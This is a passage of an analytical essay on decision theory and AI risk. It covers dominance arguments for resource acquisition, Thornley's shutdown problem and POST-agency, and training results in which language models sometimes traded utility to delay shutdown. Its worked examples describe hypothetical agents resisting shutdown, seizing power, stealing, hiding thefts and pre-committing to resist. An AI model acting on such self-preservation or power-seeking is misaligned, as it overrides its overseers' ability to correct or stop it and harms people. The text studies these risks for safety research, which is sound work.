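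### The consistency the dominance argument needs

Economists have studied the wish for more options in its own right. *Preference for Commitment* (Dean, 2022) explains that a standard decision maker ranks a menu by its best item, so adding an item can never make the menu worse, though it often makes the menu no better. If someone likes steak more than fish, a menu with both is exactly as good as one with steak alone. But someone who doesn't know which they will feel like eating tomorrow may prefer the menu with both.

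Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, described such a person with three conditions. Their ranking of menus is complete and transitive. Every menu is at least as good as any menu it contains. And if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference when the menu already has further items on it. Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if unsure which of several utility functions they will have when they choose. They value a menu A at

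V(A) = Σ max uₛ(a),

where the maximum runs over the items a on the menu and the sum over the possible functions uₛ.

This measure adds up the best scores available to each utility function. Going from (5, 5) alone to a choice among (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) raises it from 5 + 5 to 10 + 10. That gives Kreps's agent a reason to want more options, because it will have only one of the functions when it chooses and can then take the option that is best for that function. The unanimity agent has both functions at once, and no option scores 10 on both, so the higher total doesn't give it the same reason. An agent that expects its goals or circumstances to change therefore has a stronger reason to collect resources than an agent whose present goals conflict.

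Kreps assumed, but did not derive, that a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains. The dominance argument has the same premise, with resources in place of options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to agents that sometimes violate this assumption. For example, someone on a diet may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves cake, because they expect to be tempted. Their preferences over menus can still be perfectly consistent, so no general requirement of consistency makes agents want more options.

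Incomplete preferences may push an agent towards flexibility or away from it. The decision maker of Danan and colleagues dislikes having to choose between options it can't rank, and wants fewer of them. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017) examines an agent that responds to doubt by keeping its options open. Under standard independence and continuity assumptions about menus, even the slightest indecisiveness forces this agent to prefer flexibility everywhere, including where it would otherwise have wanted to limit its own options. The two agents may have the same gaps in their preferences but respond to them differently, so we would have to know how an AI system responds to such gaps before predicting that it will accumulate options.

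The dominance argument needs much less than Kreps's conditions. It compares only situations in which one set of options contains the other, so it applies even if the agent can't rank most pairs of sets, and it doesn't need his condition about further items. It does require the agent's later choices to serve the standards by which it now judges its options. Stable preferences that satisfy the expected-utility axioms guarantee this, which is why the issue doesn't arise in Tarsney's model. An agent without such preferences must be able to make a plan and stick to it. Thornley's and Petersen's agents rely on much the same ability to avoid money pumps while keeping their preferences incomplete, so an agent with this ability can use extra options without being led into a loss by them.

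## What does dominance predict when acquiring resources has a cost?

An agent usually has to give up or risk something to get more resources. The chess-playing agent's data centre took up some wild land, and even that small loss meant that dominance could not predict the agent's choice. A chance of failure can have the same effect.

Suppose the same agent can borrow money to buy a company whose profits would pay for much more chess and protect a little more land. If the agent doesn't buy the company, it scores 5 on chess and 5 on land, written (5, 5). If the purchase succeeds, it gets (9, 6). But with probability p, the purchase bankrupts the agent, and it gets (0, 0).

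Buying has an expected score of 9(1 − p) for chess and 6(1 − p) for land. It is better for chess if 9(1 − p) > 5, which means p < 4/9 (about 0.444), and better for land if 6(1 − p) > 5, which means p < 1/6 (about 0.167). So a unanimity agent must buy if p is below 1/6 and stay put if p is above 4/9. Between these values, buying is better for chess but worse for land, so the agent has no preference and may do either.

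An agent that maximises the sum of the two scores buys if 15(1 − p) > 10, so p must be below 1/3. A bargaining agent with a fallback of (0, 0) compares the products of the scores. It buys if 54(1 − p)² > 25, so p must be below about 0.320.

| Risk of bankruptcy | Expected scores from buying | Unanimity agent | Equal-weight maximiser | Bargaining agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (8.1, 5.4) | must buy | buys | buys |
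| 0.25 | (6.75, 4.5) | may do either | buys | buys |
| 0.40 | (5.4, 3.6) | may do either | stays put | stays put |
| 0.50 | (4.5, 3) | must stay put | stays put | stays put |

In general, if a function scores staying put at s, success at g and failure at f, with f below both, then buying is better on that function when

p < (g − s)/(g − f).

A unanimity agent must buy if p is below the lowest of its functions' thresholds, and must not buy if p is above the highest. Adding a function can widen the range between those two thresholds but never narrow it.

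The size of the gain on one function does not affect the lower threshold. If a successful purchase gave (900, 6) instead of (9, 6), the equal-weight maximiser would buy at any risk below about 0.989, and the bargaining agent at any risk below about 0.932. The unanimity agent would still be required to buy only at risks below 0.167, because the gain on land would be unchanged.

### Why completeness matters in the middle range

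The bargaining agent violates Independence, so it isn't an expected-utility maximiser, but it satisfies Completeness and has a definite answer at every level of risk. The unanimity agent satisfies Independence but not Completeness, and it has no answer at risk levels between 0.167 and 0.444. So Completeness, more than expected utility as such, determines behaviour in that middle range.

The bargaining agent can toss a biased coin to decide whether to buy. If p is between about 0.306 and 1/3, doing so gives a higher product than either buying or staying put. The agent still has a definite policy in this range. At p = 0.32, for example, it does best if it buys with a probability of about 0.49.

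Knowing that an agent has complete preferences doesn't tell us where its threshold lies. An expected-utility maximiser that gives chess a weight of w and land a weight of 1 − w will buy if

p < (1 + 3w)/(6 + 3w).

This threshold rises from 1/6 when only land counts to 4/9 when only chess counts. So if we knew that the agent maximised some weighted sum but not which one, we could predict its choice only below 1/6 and above 4/9, just as with the unanimity agent. Even if the coherence argument were sound, we would need to know the weights to predict the agent's choice between those values.

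When an agent's preferences are complete, we can use its past choices to predict later ones. If an agent with complete, transitive preferences strictly prefers to buy at a risk of 0.3, it will also buy at 0.25, because the second gamble is better on both functions. But a unanimity agent that bought at 0.3 may decline to buy at 0.25 the next day, even though its preferences haven't changed.

### Required, permitted and actual choices

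Bradley distinguishes the choices that an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and those the agent actually makes. In the middle range, buying and staying put are both permitted and neither is mandatory, so the preferences don't determine which the agent chooses.

The economist Bewley, in *Knightian decision theory*, accepts a similar limit for agents that are uncertain about probabilities. His theory can identify which decisions are undominated and which the agent prefers to the status quo, but it can't predict decisions from preferences alone. He grants that this may look like a defect, but suspects that the indeterminacy is real. Such indeterminacy can arise even for an agent with a single goal. Suppose our agent cares only about chess, but its evidence is compatible with any risk of bankruptcy from 0.3 to 0.6. The expected score from buying could then be anywhere from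 6.3 down to 3.6, so buying may be better or worse than a score of 5.

Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. If staying put is the status quo, a unanimity agent with inertia buys only when dominance requires it to, at a risk of about 0.167 or less. If the purchase is already under way and is the status quo, the agent abandons it only if it prefers (5, 5), which happens at a risk of about 0.444 or more. So at a risk of 0.3, the agent won't buy the company if the purchase hasn't started, but will complete the purchase if it has. Inertia makes the agent predictable, but it favours restraint only when not buying is the status quo.

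In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth and Sami Petersen disagreed over what a preferential gap means. Wentworth took it to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other, which is close to inertia. Petersen took it to mean that the agent may pick either. He called such choices arbitrary only to mean that more than one option was permitted, so an agent might still use some further rule to decide.

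If there is no further rule and the agent tosses a fair coin to decide on each purchase in the middle range, it will turn down ten out of ten only about once in a thousand times. An agent can therefore be very likely to acquire resources even when it is only permitted, and not required, to do so.

Planning ahead can also make an optional purchase required, as in Soares's example of the two offers. Suppose the agent has two holdings, each worth (5, 5), and can stake each of them on a different purchase. One purchase is the same as before, and the other swaps the scores for chess and land, so that success gives (6, 9). At a risk of 0.25, the first changes the expected scores by (+1.75, −0.5) and the second by (−0.5, +1.75). The agent has no preference between making and refusing either purchase alone. But making both changes the total by (+1.25, +1.25), so a plan to refuse both is dominated,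 and an agent that compares whole plans must make at least one.

The same holds whenever the risk is below 1/3. Above 1/3, making both purchases is worse on both functions than making neither, so the agent must refuse at least one. It may still make one if the risk is below 0.444. So an agent that expects a balanced stream of opportunities has more reason to acquire resources than its response to any single opportunity would suggest.

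### How much risk is power worth?

Tarsney asks when an expected-utility maximiser would run a risk to gain power. In his example, the agent can settle for the less powerful of two positions, or try for the more powerful one and accept a probability p of some outcome it likes less. If the more powerful position widens its options in every direction, any maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will take the risk when p is small enough. If the position only adds some options, the agent's willingness to take a risk depends on whether those options are useful to it. Either way, it wouldn't take any risk to end up with fewer options.

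A unanimity agent is required to buy in fewer cases. Suppose it has a third function for poems written, which gives 5 if the agent stays put, 5 if the purchase succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the purchase can't fail, buying dominates staying put, because it is better for chess and land and no worse for poems. With a 0.001 chance of bankruptcy, buying has an expected score of 4.995 for poems, compared with 5 for staying put, so the agent is no longer required to buy.

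The dominance argument assumes that having more resources is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. This is enough to favor acquiring resources only when doing so has no downside. If the attempt could fail and make things worse by some standards, the risk is justified only if having the resources would be better, not just equally good, by each of those standards.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then power is useful by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but that is no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to collect them. On this definition, what counts as power also depends on the agent's ends, so we can't tell what power looks like for an agent whose ends we don't know. Gallow also doubts that power should be defined as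 having more options, because more options take longer to consider and having them can make others resentful.

Tarsney replies that agents will run some risk for power. This is true of expected-utility maximisers whose options widen in every direction, and it doesn't follow from a definition alone. But the risk they accept can be very small. If a successful purchase gave (5.05, 5.05), the highest acceptable chance of a bad outcome under both functions would be 0.05/5.05, or about 1%. Tarsney says the most interesting question is how likely a superintelligent agent would be to seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure was costly. He leaves this open because the answer depends on how the agent's goals arise and what costs it would face.

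Gallow distinguishes whether something would be useful for an agent to have from whether it would be rational for the agent to pursue it, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and he might fail.

Some people have told Gallow that this matters less for a superintelligence, because it could acquire resources at much lower cost. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that its costs are low means assuming something about its desires. This seems right about some costs but not others. A more capable agent may well have a lower risk of bankruptcy, whatever it wants. But if building up the company would destroy some wild land, so that even success gave (9, 4.9), no increase in the agent's ability to complete the purchase would make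 buying dominate staying put. Greater ability might help the agent find a way to expand without destroying land, but we can't assume there is one.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the same distinction to agents with several goals. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that predictions of catastrophe require the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

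Dominance neither requires nor forbids an agent with Thorstad's scruples to rob a bank. Suppose our agent could get the company by fraud, with no risk of failure, and had a third function for honesty that would fall from 5 to 2 if it did so. It would then choose between (5, 5, 5) and (9, 6, 2). A unanimity agent may choose either. An agent that maximises the sum commits the fraud, since 17 is more than 15. A maximiser would be sure to stay honest only if it gave honesty more than 5/3 times the weight it gave chess or land. Thorstad's example counts against the claim that an agent with several goals must seek power whatever it has to give up, but it does not show that having several goals will stop an agent from seeking power. That depends on how the agent settles conflicts among its goals.

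### Why power has no complete ranking

Costs and preferential gaps can prevent predictions, and so can difficulty in comparing power. Even when we know that an agent maximises expected utility, we may be unable to say which of two positions gives it more power. The simplest ranking counts one position as more powerful than another only if its set of available lotteries contains the other's. This ranking works like the preferences of a unanimity agent, because one set contains another exactly when every possible expected-utility maximiser would find it at least as good. If maximisers with different goals would disagree about which set is better, neither position counts as more powerful.

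Tarsney considers a numerical measure that might fill these gaps. It takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give to that set, and averages the results. Because it ranks every pair of positions, it is subject to his Proposition 5, the result described earlier that rules out any complete ranking.

The averaging measure gives 31/48 both to eliminating one of four outcomes and to boosting one. If the measure predicted choices correctly, random agents would be equally likely to choose either option, but their chances of choosing each depend on how many of them are easy to please. Tarsney's proof first considers ways of drawing agents that produce only easily pleased agents, or only agents that want a single outcome. These violate his condition that no region of possible goals is ruled out, but ways of drawing agents that satisfy the condition can come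 as close to them as we like, so the counterexample still holds.

The same disagreement can occur within a single agent. Suppose one of its functions gives 1 to A, B and C and 0 to D, and the other gives 1 to A and 0 to the rest. Eliminating D gives expected scores of (1, 1/3), and boosting A gives (5/6, 1/2). A unanimity agent has no preference between them. The agent can have either kind of influence without giving up anything except the other.

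### Is absolute power an exception?

Tarsney's exception for absolute or nearly absolute power relies on the agent maximising expected utility. With absolute power, a maximiser could choose the outcome it values most, so it might give up a lot or take large risks to get such power, unless its prospects without it were already very good or it had to give up too much.

This argument doesn't carry over to every unanimity agent. Suppose the agent with (5, 5) can try for absolute power, with a probability p of ending up with (0, 0). Suppose also that chess and wild land compete for all resources, so the best it can do with absolute power is (10, 0), (0, 10) or a gamble between them. The two scores never total more than 10, which the agent already has. Any risk would therefore lower at least one of its expected scores, so it is never required to try. A maximiser that gave chess a weight of 0.7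 would try at any risk below 2/7, or about 0.286, because absolute power would raise its utility from 5 to 7.

If there were also an outcome that scored (9, 9), a unanimity agent would have to try at any risk below 4/9. In general, it must take the gamble if maximisers with every possible set of weights would strictly prefer to. So Tarsney's exception also applies to this agent if absolute power would let it do much better by all its standards at once.

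An agent with a few unrelated goals in a large world will often be in that position. Suppose there are two functions and 1,000 outcomes, and we draw every score independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring above 0.9 on both functions, so at least one outcome almost certainly does. With ten functions, each outcome's chance of scoring above 0.9 on all of them falls to 1 in 10 billion. If a developer gave the system opposing goals, adding more outcomes might not help.

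Even if its goals don't conflict, a unanimity agent may not be required to try for absolute power if it is already fully satisfied by one of its standards. Suppose the land function can't go above 5, because the agent already protects all the land it cares about, and absolute power would give it (10, 5). Any risk of ending up with nothing lowers the expected score for land, so the agent isn't required to try. It is still allowed to try at any risk below 1/2, because the attempt would raise its expected score for chess. The equal-weight maximiser would try at any risk below 1/3. Tarsney's caveat about agents that already have good prospects therefore covers a unanimity agent that is satisfied by just one of its standards, whereas a maximiser's prospects have to be good for its goals as a whole.

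## Does resisting shutdown depend on complete preferences?

An agent can't pursue most goals after it shuts down, which is why Omohundro listed self-preservation alongside resource acquisition among the basic AI drives. But extra resources can be better by every standard an agent has if it gives up nothing to get them, whereas resisting shutdown usually requires giving something up and is worthwhile only if the agent prefers to run for longer. Thornley has tried to use this difference by designing agents with preferential gaps wherever a preference would make them resist shutdown.

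### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) concerns an agent with a button that turns it off. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The First Theorem covers attempts that change only the probability of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

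The theorem has six conditions, and Completeness isn't one of them. The most important is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X (with Y otherwise) to a lower one. The agent must also think at least one step ahead, and its preferences must be transitive and must not depend on what else is on offer. It must not mind tampering in itself. If it is indifferent between two things, it must also be indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other. So an agent with many preferential gaps will still tamper with the button wherever it has a preference about the result.

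The Second Theorem relies on completeness. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences, and has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y. Thornley applies this to an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. This gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs, because each short run can tie with only one long run. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one length to the other, and by the First Theorem it may then have a reason to tamper.

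The Third Theorem covers attempts to influence the shutdown button that require the agent to give something up. Suppose an agent would rather achieve 4 now and 8 at the next step than 5 at both. If its preferences are complete, it must either prefer one of these two options or be indifferent between them: 5 at both steps, and 5 now followed by shutdown. If it prefers 5 at both steps or is indifferent, then by Transitivity it prefers 4 now and 8 later to 5 now and shutdown, so it would give up 1 now to keep people from pressing the button. If it prefers the shutdown, then by a similar argument it would give up something now to get the button pressed. The more patient the agent, the more it would give up. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with a preferential gap, because that agent can prefer 4 now and 8 later to 5 at both steps without preferring either to 5 now and shutdown.

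These results are about what agents prefer, and showing that a machine would be dangerous takes further premises. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and the formal versions of the problem need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they can support worries about existential risk. Thornley mainly uses the theorems to guide design. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with the shutdown button, we have to be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. He chooses to give up Completeness rather than take the obvious route of training the agent to dislike tampering, because he doubts that anyone could become confident that the dislike was general and strong enough.

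### Preferences between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the time before shutdown. The agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. The fact-discovering agent would always take five facts over four if both runs were short or both were long, but would choose at random in all 36 pairs where one run was short and the other long.

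Thornley answers the objection that such an agent would also resist shutdown at random by arguing that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between one definite length and another. Whatever it does, it gives every length some probability, since otherwise no evidence could persuade it that it had been wrong to rule any of them out. Complying and resisting are therefore lotteries over the same lengths with different probabilities.

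Thornley needs another principle to say how the agent chooses between such lotteries. In his example, an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you would not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. He expects competent agents not to give anything up to shift probability between things they have no preference between. From this and POST, with some further conditions on lotteries, he derives a principle he calls Neutrality. The agent chooses one lottery over another, whatever the odds of each length, if the first is at least as good for every possible length, given that shutdown comes then, and better for at least one. Thornley called a similar principle Timestep Dominance in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*.

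For example, suppose an agent that complies has even odds of shutdown at step 1, with a total utility of 3, or at step 2, with a total of 6. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. Resisting lowers each total by 1 but changes the odds to 10% for step 1 and 90% for step 2. The expected utility of resisting is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7, so an expected-utility maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the totals separately for each shutdown time, 2 with 3 and 5 with 6. Resisting is worse in both cases, so it is dominated, and the agent complies.

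Now suppose the agent finds free computing power that raises the totals to 4 and 8 without changing the odds. Both the neutral agent and the maximiser would take it. A dominance principle can therefore lead an agent to acquire resources without leading it to give anything up to resist shutdown.

Dominance reasoning of this kind has a bad reputation when your choice affects the odds. Thornley discusses a case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not you come back to a smashed windscreen, you would rather not have paid. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley answers that you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. His agent has no such preference for a longer run over a shorter one. The answer is fair, but it means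 that Neutrality depends on how reliably training produces an agent without that preference.

### Why gaps alone don't prevent resistance

The unanimity agent can satisfy POST and still resist shutdown. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 9, and the agent has two functions. One adds 10 to the utility of every two-step trajectory, and the other subtracts 10 from it. The first function ranks every two-step trajectory above every one-step trajectory, and the second does the reverse, so the agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Complying has an expected score of 9.5 on the first function and −0.5 on the second, while resisting has 13.7 and −4.3. Since resisting scores higher on the first function and complying scores higher on the second, the agent may do either.

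Thornley's agent also follows the principle from the ice cream shop, which can lead it to steal when a maximiser wouldn't. If the agent has to steal the computing power, and the theft raises the chance of shutdown at step 1 to 90%, the expected utility of stealing falls to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4. The maximiser would rather comply, for an expected utility of 4.5. The neutral agent steals, because stealing gives it more utility if shutdown comes at step 1 (4 rather than 3) and if it comes later (8 rather than 6).

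| Alternative to complying | Chance of shutdown at step 1 | Utility at step 1, step 2 | Expected utility | Maximiser | Unanimity agent | Neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to resist | 0.1 | 2, 5 | 4.7 | resists | may do either | complies |
| Take free resources | 0.5 | 4, 8 | 6 | takes them | takes them | takes them |
| Steal resources | 0.9 | 4, 8 | 4.4 | declines | may do either | steals |

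Neutrality gives no answer when an option is better for one length and worse for another, as most investments are. Suppose an agent can take $1 now or invest it and get $3 later. Taking the dollar yields $1 whenever shutdown comes, while investing yields nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late. Thornley therefore extends the principle to Neutrality+. The agent adds up its expected utility given each length, ignoring how likely each length is, and takes the option with the highest sum. Here it invests, because the sum is 3 for investing and 2 for taking the dollar. Training has to set how much a gain at one length counts against a gain at another, and developers can choose this scale to make the agent act as though early shutdown were as unlikely as they like. The agent then behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes, although it may know that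 it can.

An agent that follows Neutrality+ has complete preferences over all the lotteries it will actually face once deployed. Like the bargaining agent, it does so while violating Independence. Thornley says that gaps in the agent's preferences play a "vital but indirect role". In his account, training uses choices between runs of different lengths to create these gaps, so that the agent later ignores the probability of each length. An agent resists shutdown if it ranks longer runs above shorter ones and gives up utility to make the longer ones more likely, which doesn't follow from having complete preferences over its real options.

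### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) made the first attempt to train such preferences in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Their agents collected coins on a small grid and learned by a simple method that needs no neural network. In a typical grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and then reach a coin worth 4. An agent trained with an ordinary reward learns to press the button every time.

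The researchers changed the reward so that repeating a length pays less. The agent goes through the same grid many times. In round i, a coin of value c earns

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. Suppose that λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent pressed the button in round 1. If it presses it again in round 2, its reward is multiplied by 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95. If it doesn't, the multiplier is 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05. The agent can't see or remember its earlier rounds, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible, and the researchers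 proved that every policy that maximises this reward over more than one round does so.

The 2024 agents learned to do this, but each had encountered only one grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 that were not rotations or reflections of any training grid. They measured neutrality by entropy, which is 1 for a fair coin toss between two lengths and 0 for always choosing the same length. Agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 under one learning algorithm and 0.77 under another, roughly the score for splitting choices 79 to 21.

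The new agents also collected about 74% of the coins available at the length they chose, against 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from overfitting. But this measure of usefulness leaves out some of what an agent loses by being neutral. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that presses the button half the time gets the maximum score but collects 3 on average, when it could have collected 4. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total collected would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but they don't use it because the agent with the highest total would always choose the longer run.

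A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted in June 2026, applies the method to two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 2,048 prompts. In one prompt, the model is writing a policy memo and can either deliver a memo scoring 7 or 6 by the default shutdown time, or request more time and deliver one scoring 10 or 8. Before training, the average probability of choosing the longer runs was 0.995 for Qwen and 0.789 for Llama. After training, the averages were 0.487 and 0.502 on 500 prompts about kinds of task that neither model had trained on. On these prompts, the models almost never chose the worse result at either length. The high probabilities before training don't necessarily show a preference for running longer, since in the memo example the longer run also earns a higher score.

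In the most relevant test, the models faced situations that training had not covered, similar to the worked example above. In one prompt, a model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, when its draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, when its draft would score 9. It can spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, but the drafts would then score 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but the draft would score 1 point lower at either shutdown time, so a neutral agent would leave the odds alone.

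| Model | Mean probability of changing the odds, before and after training | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620, 0.297 | 0.594, 0.006 |
| Llama | 0.418, 0.227 | 0.530, 0.000 |

If training the models to choose at random had just made them more random everywhere, both averages should have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's went past 0.5 and Llama's moved further from it. This is evidence that a lack of preference between lengths can carry over to choices about odds. The result is still some way from Neutrality, under which the probability of giving something up to delay shutdown should be 0. A model that did this with probability 0.297 each time would have only about a 3% chance of never doing it on ten occasions. If it always gave its most likely answer instead, it would hardly ever do it.

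### Can such preferences be trained and kept?

A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* thought it unlikely that training could instil timestep dominance in a way that generalises robustly. The commenter also asked whose probabilities the principle refers to. The agent's own probabilities may be incoherent. If they come instead from an idealised description of the world, the agent will often not know which of its options are dominated.

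The 2026 results partly answer this objection, because the language models had trained only on choices between definite lengths. But the models were given the odds in the prompt and didn't have to work them out. Thornley is optimistic because POST is a simple condition. It permits almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, so developers don't have to get the agent's goals right at the first attempt. If the agent has POST, they can shut it down and try again. That makes POST easier to achieve than full agreement with human values, though developers still have to do so before the agent can resist shutdown.

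Another worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences may come to act as though they were complete, by trammelling or by a contract among its utility functions, and might fill the gaps with a preference for running longer. In the discussion under *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley replied that, on his proposal, the agent already strictly prefers complying to resisting. Filling in the missing preferences wouldn't reverse the ones it has. This reply works for a neutral agent wherever resisting is worse for every length of time the agent might run. It wouldn't work for the unanimity agent, which has no preference between complying and resisting and could acquire either one.

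The neutral agent's violation of Independence is harder to explain away, because it can give the agent a reason to bind itself in advance. In an example Thornley adapts from an earlier paper by Soares and colleagues, an agent will have made $2 by the end of step 2. It then faces a coin toss. If it loses, it makes nothing more and shuts down at step 4. If it wins, reaching step 4 would earn it another $3, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down at step 3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will cut this chance to 20%.

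If shutdown comes at step 3, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes at step 4, it can expect 2 + 3 × 0.1/0.6 = $2.50 without the robot and 2 + 3 × 0.4/0.9 = $3.33 with it, because a late shutdown is stronger evidence of the good future when the agent has the robot. A neutral agent will therefore build the robot if it is free. Thornley calls this managing the news. If the robot costs $1, both amounts with the robot fall by $1, and an agent that follows Neutrality+ and counts both lengths equally won't build it. On these numbers, it would build the robot at any cost below about 42 cents.

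Once the coin has landed, the agent no longer wants to spend resources on resisting shutdown. Thornley concludes that the problem arises only for agents that can commit themselves, or something they control, to a course they won't later want to follow. He expects this to take significant resources, and he expects agents that do it to choose the method that uses the fewest, which will usually be easy to observe. He also argues that the useful commitment requiring the fewest resources is often harmless. An agent can raise its average for late shutdowns by arranging to shut down immediately unless it gets the very best news. He makes the same points about agents that might rewrite their own preferences to escape money pumps for Independence.

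But an agent that can adopt a plan and stick to it already has an easy way to commit itself to later actions. If a neutral agent relied on this ability to avoid money pumps, as the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* requires, it might also plan to resist shutdown in the good future and then do so. A developer who wants the agent to be both hard to exploit and easy to shut down therefore has to check that it won't carry out such plans.

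### What a neutral agent could do while it is running

The neutral agent won't give anything up to stay on, but it may prevent its shutdown as a side effect of pursuing another goal. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button. He recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This would deal with a single factory, but it is less reassuring if the agent's expansion brings most of the surrounding infrastructure under its control, because the agent may block many buttons at once without trying to.

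An agent may also choose to resist shutdown if succeeding would be evidence that it is powerful. Suppose that complying gives 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. Resisting gives 0 and 10, since an agent that has managed to resist expects to be good at making paperclips too. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, but if early and late shutdown are weighted equally, Neutrality+ favours resisting, because its totals add up to 10 rather than 4. Thornley points out that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. A feeble attempt might therefore give 0 and 11, and the agent would choose it. In his example, the attempt would raise the chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects the effect to fade as the agent learns how powerful it is.

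The agent may also build other agents to help it, and these might not be neutral. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to make a capable helper is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. Making a different kind of agent would require training it, and the first agent would then face its own alignment problem.

A larger danger is what the agent does before anyone turns it off. In Thornley's version of the theft case, an agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it makes another $100 either way. Working carries a 1% chance of early shutdown, and stealing carries a 99% chance. The expected total is $100 from working and $3 from stealing, so a maximiser works. The threat of shutdown doesn't deter the neutral agent, which steals because stealing earns more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and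 if it isn't ($102 rather than $101).

Thornley accepts this as a drawback and answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. If its preferences put enough weight on avoiding crime, working becomes the better option at every length. That is a good answer for thefts that someone notices and can reverse, but it doesn't help with an act that does irreparable harm in the first hour. A very capable agent may have more such acts available.

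A neutral agent can still have a reason to hide a theft. It won't pay for concealment just to avoid shutdown. But if the victims could recover the money without shutting the agent down, concealment would let it keep more money however long it ran before shutdown, and it might well pay for that.

Thornley wants neutral agents to protect themselves from accidents, so he suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A rubbish-collecting robot can then have a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic. Crossing at once gives it an even chance of a total utility of 4 or of being disabled with a total of 0, for an average of 2. Waiting gives it 3. The signal comes at the same time in either case, so the trajectories have the same length, and the robot can prefer to wait. By the same definition, cutting an agent's power without sending the signal would also be an accident, and the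 agent could have a reason to use resources to prevent it.

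## Do the leading arguments for AI risk rest on coherence, on dominance or on something else?

Gaps in an agent's preferences don't make it safe, because a neutral agent may still steal before anyone shuts it down. Filling the gaps wouldn't by itself make it a threat, either. Most of the leading arguments for catastrophic risk are compatible with both points because they depend on AI systems' goals and planning ability, and seldom on whether their preferences satisfy the four axioms. Few of these arguments therefore fail without the coherence premise. Their weak point is the step from "power would be useful to this system" to "this system will take enough power to cause a catastrophe", and dominance supports only part of that step.

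### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out an argument with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that make plans knowing what power could do for them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
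3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
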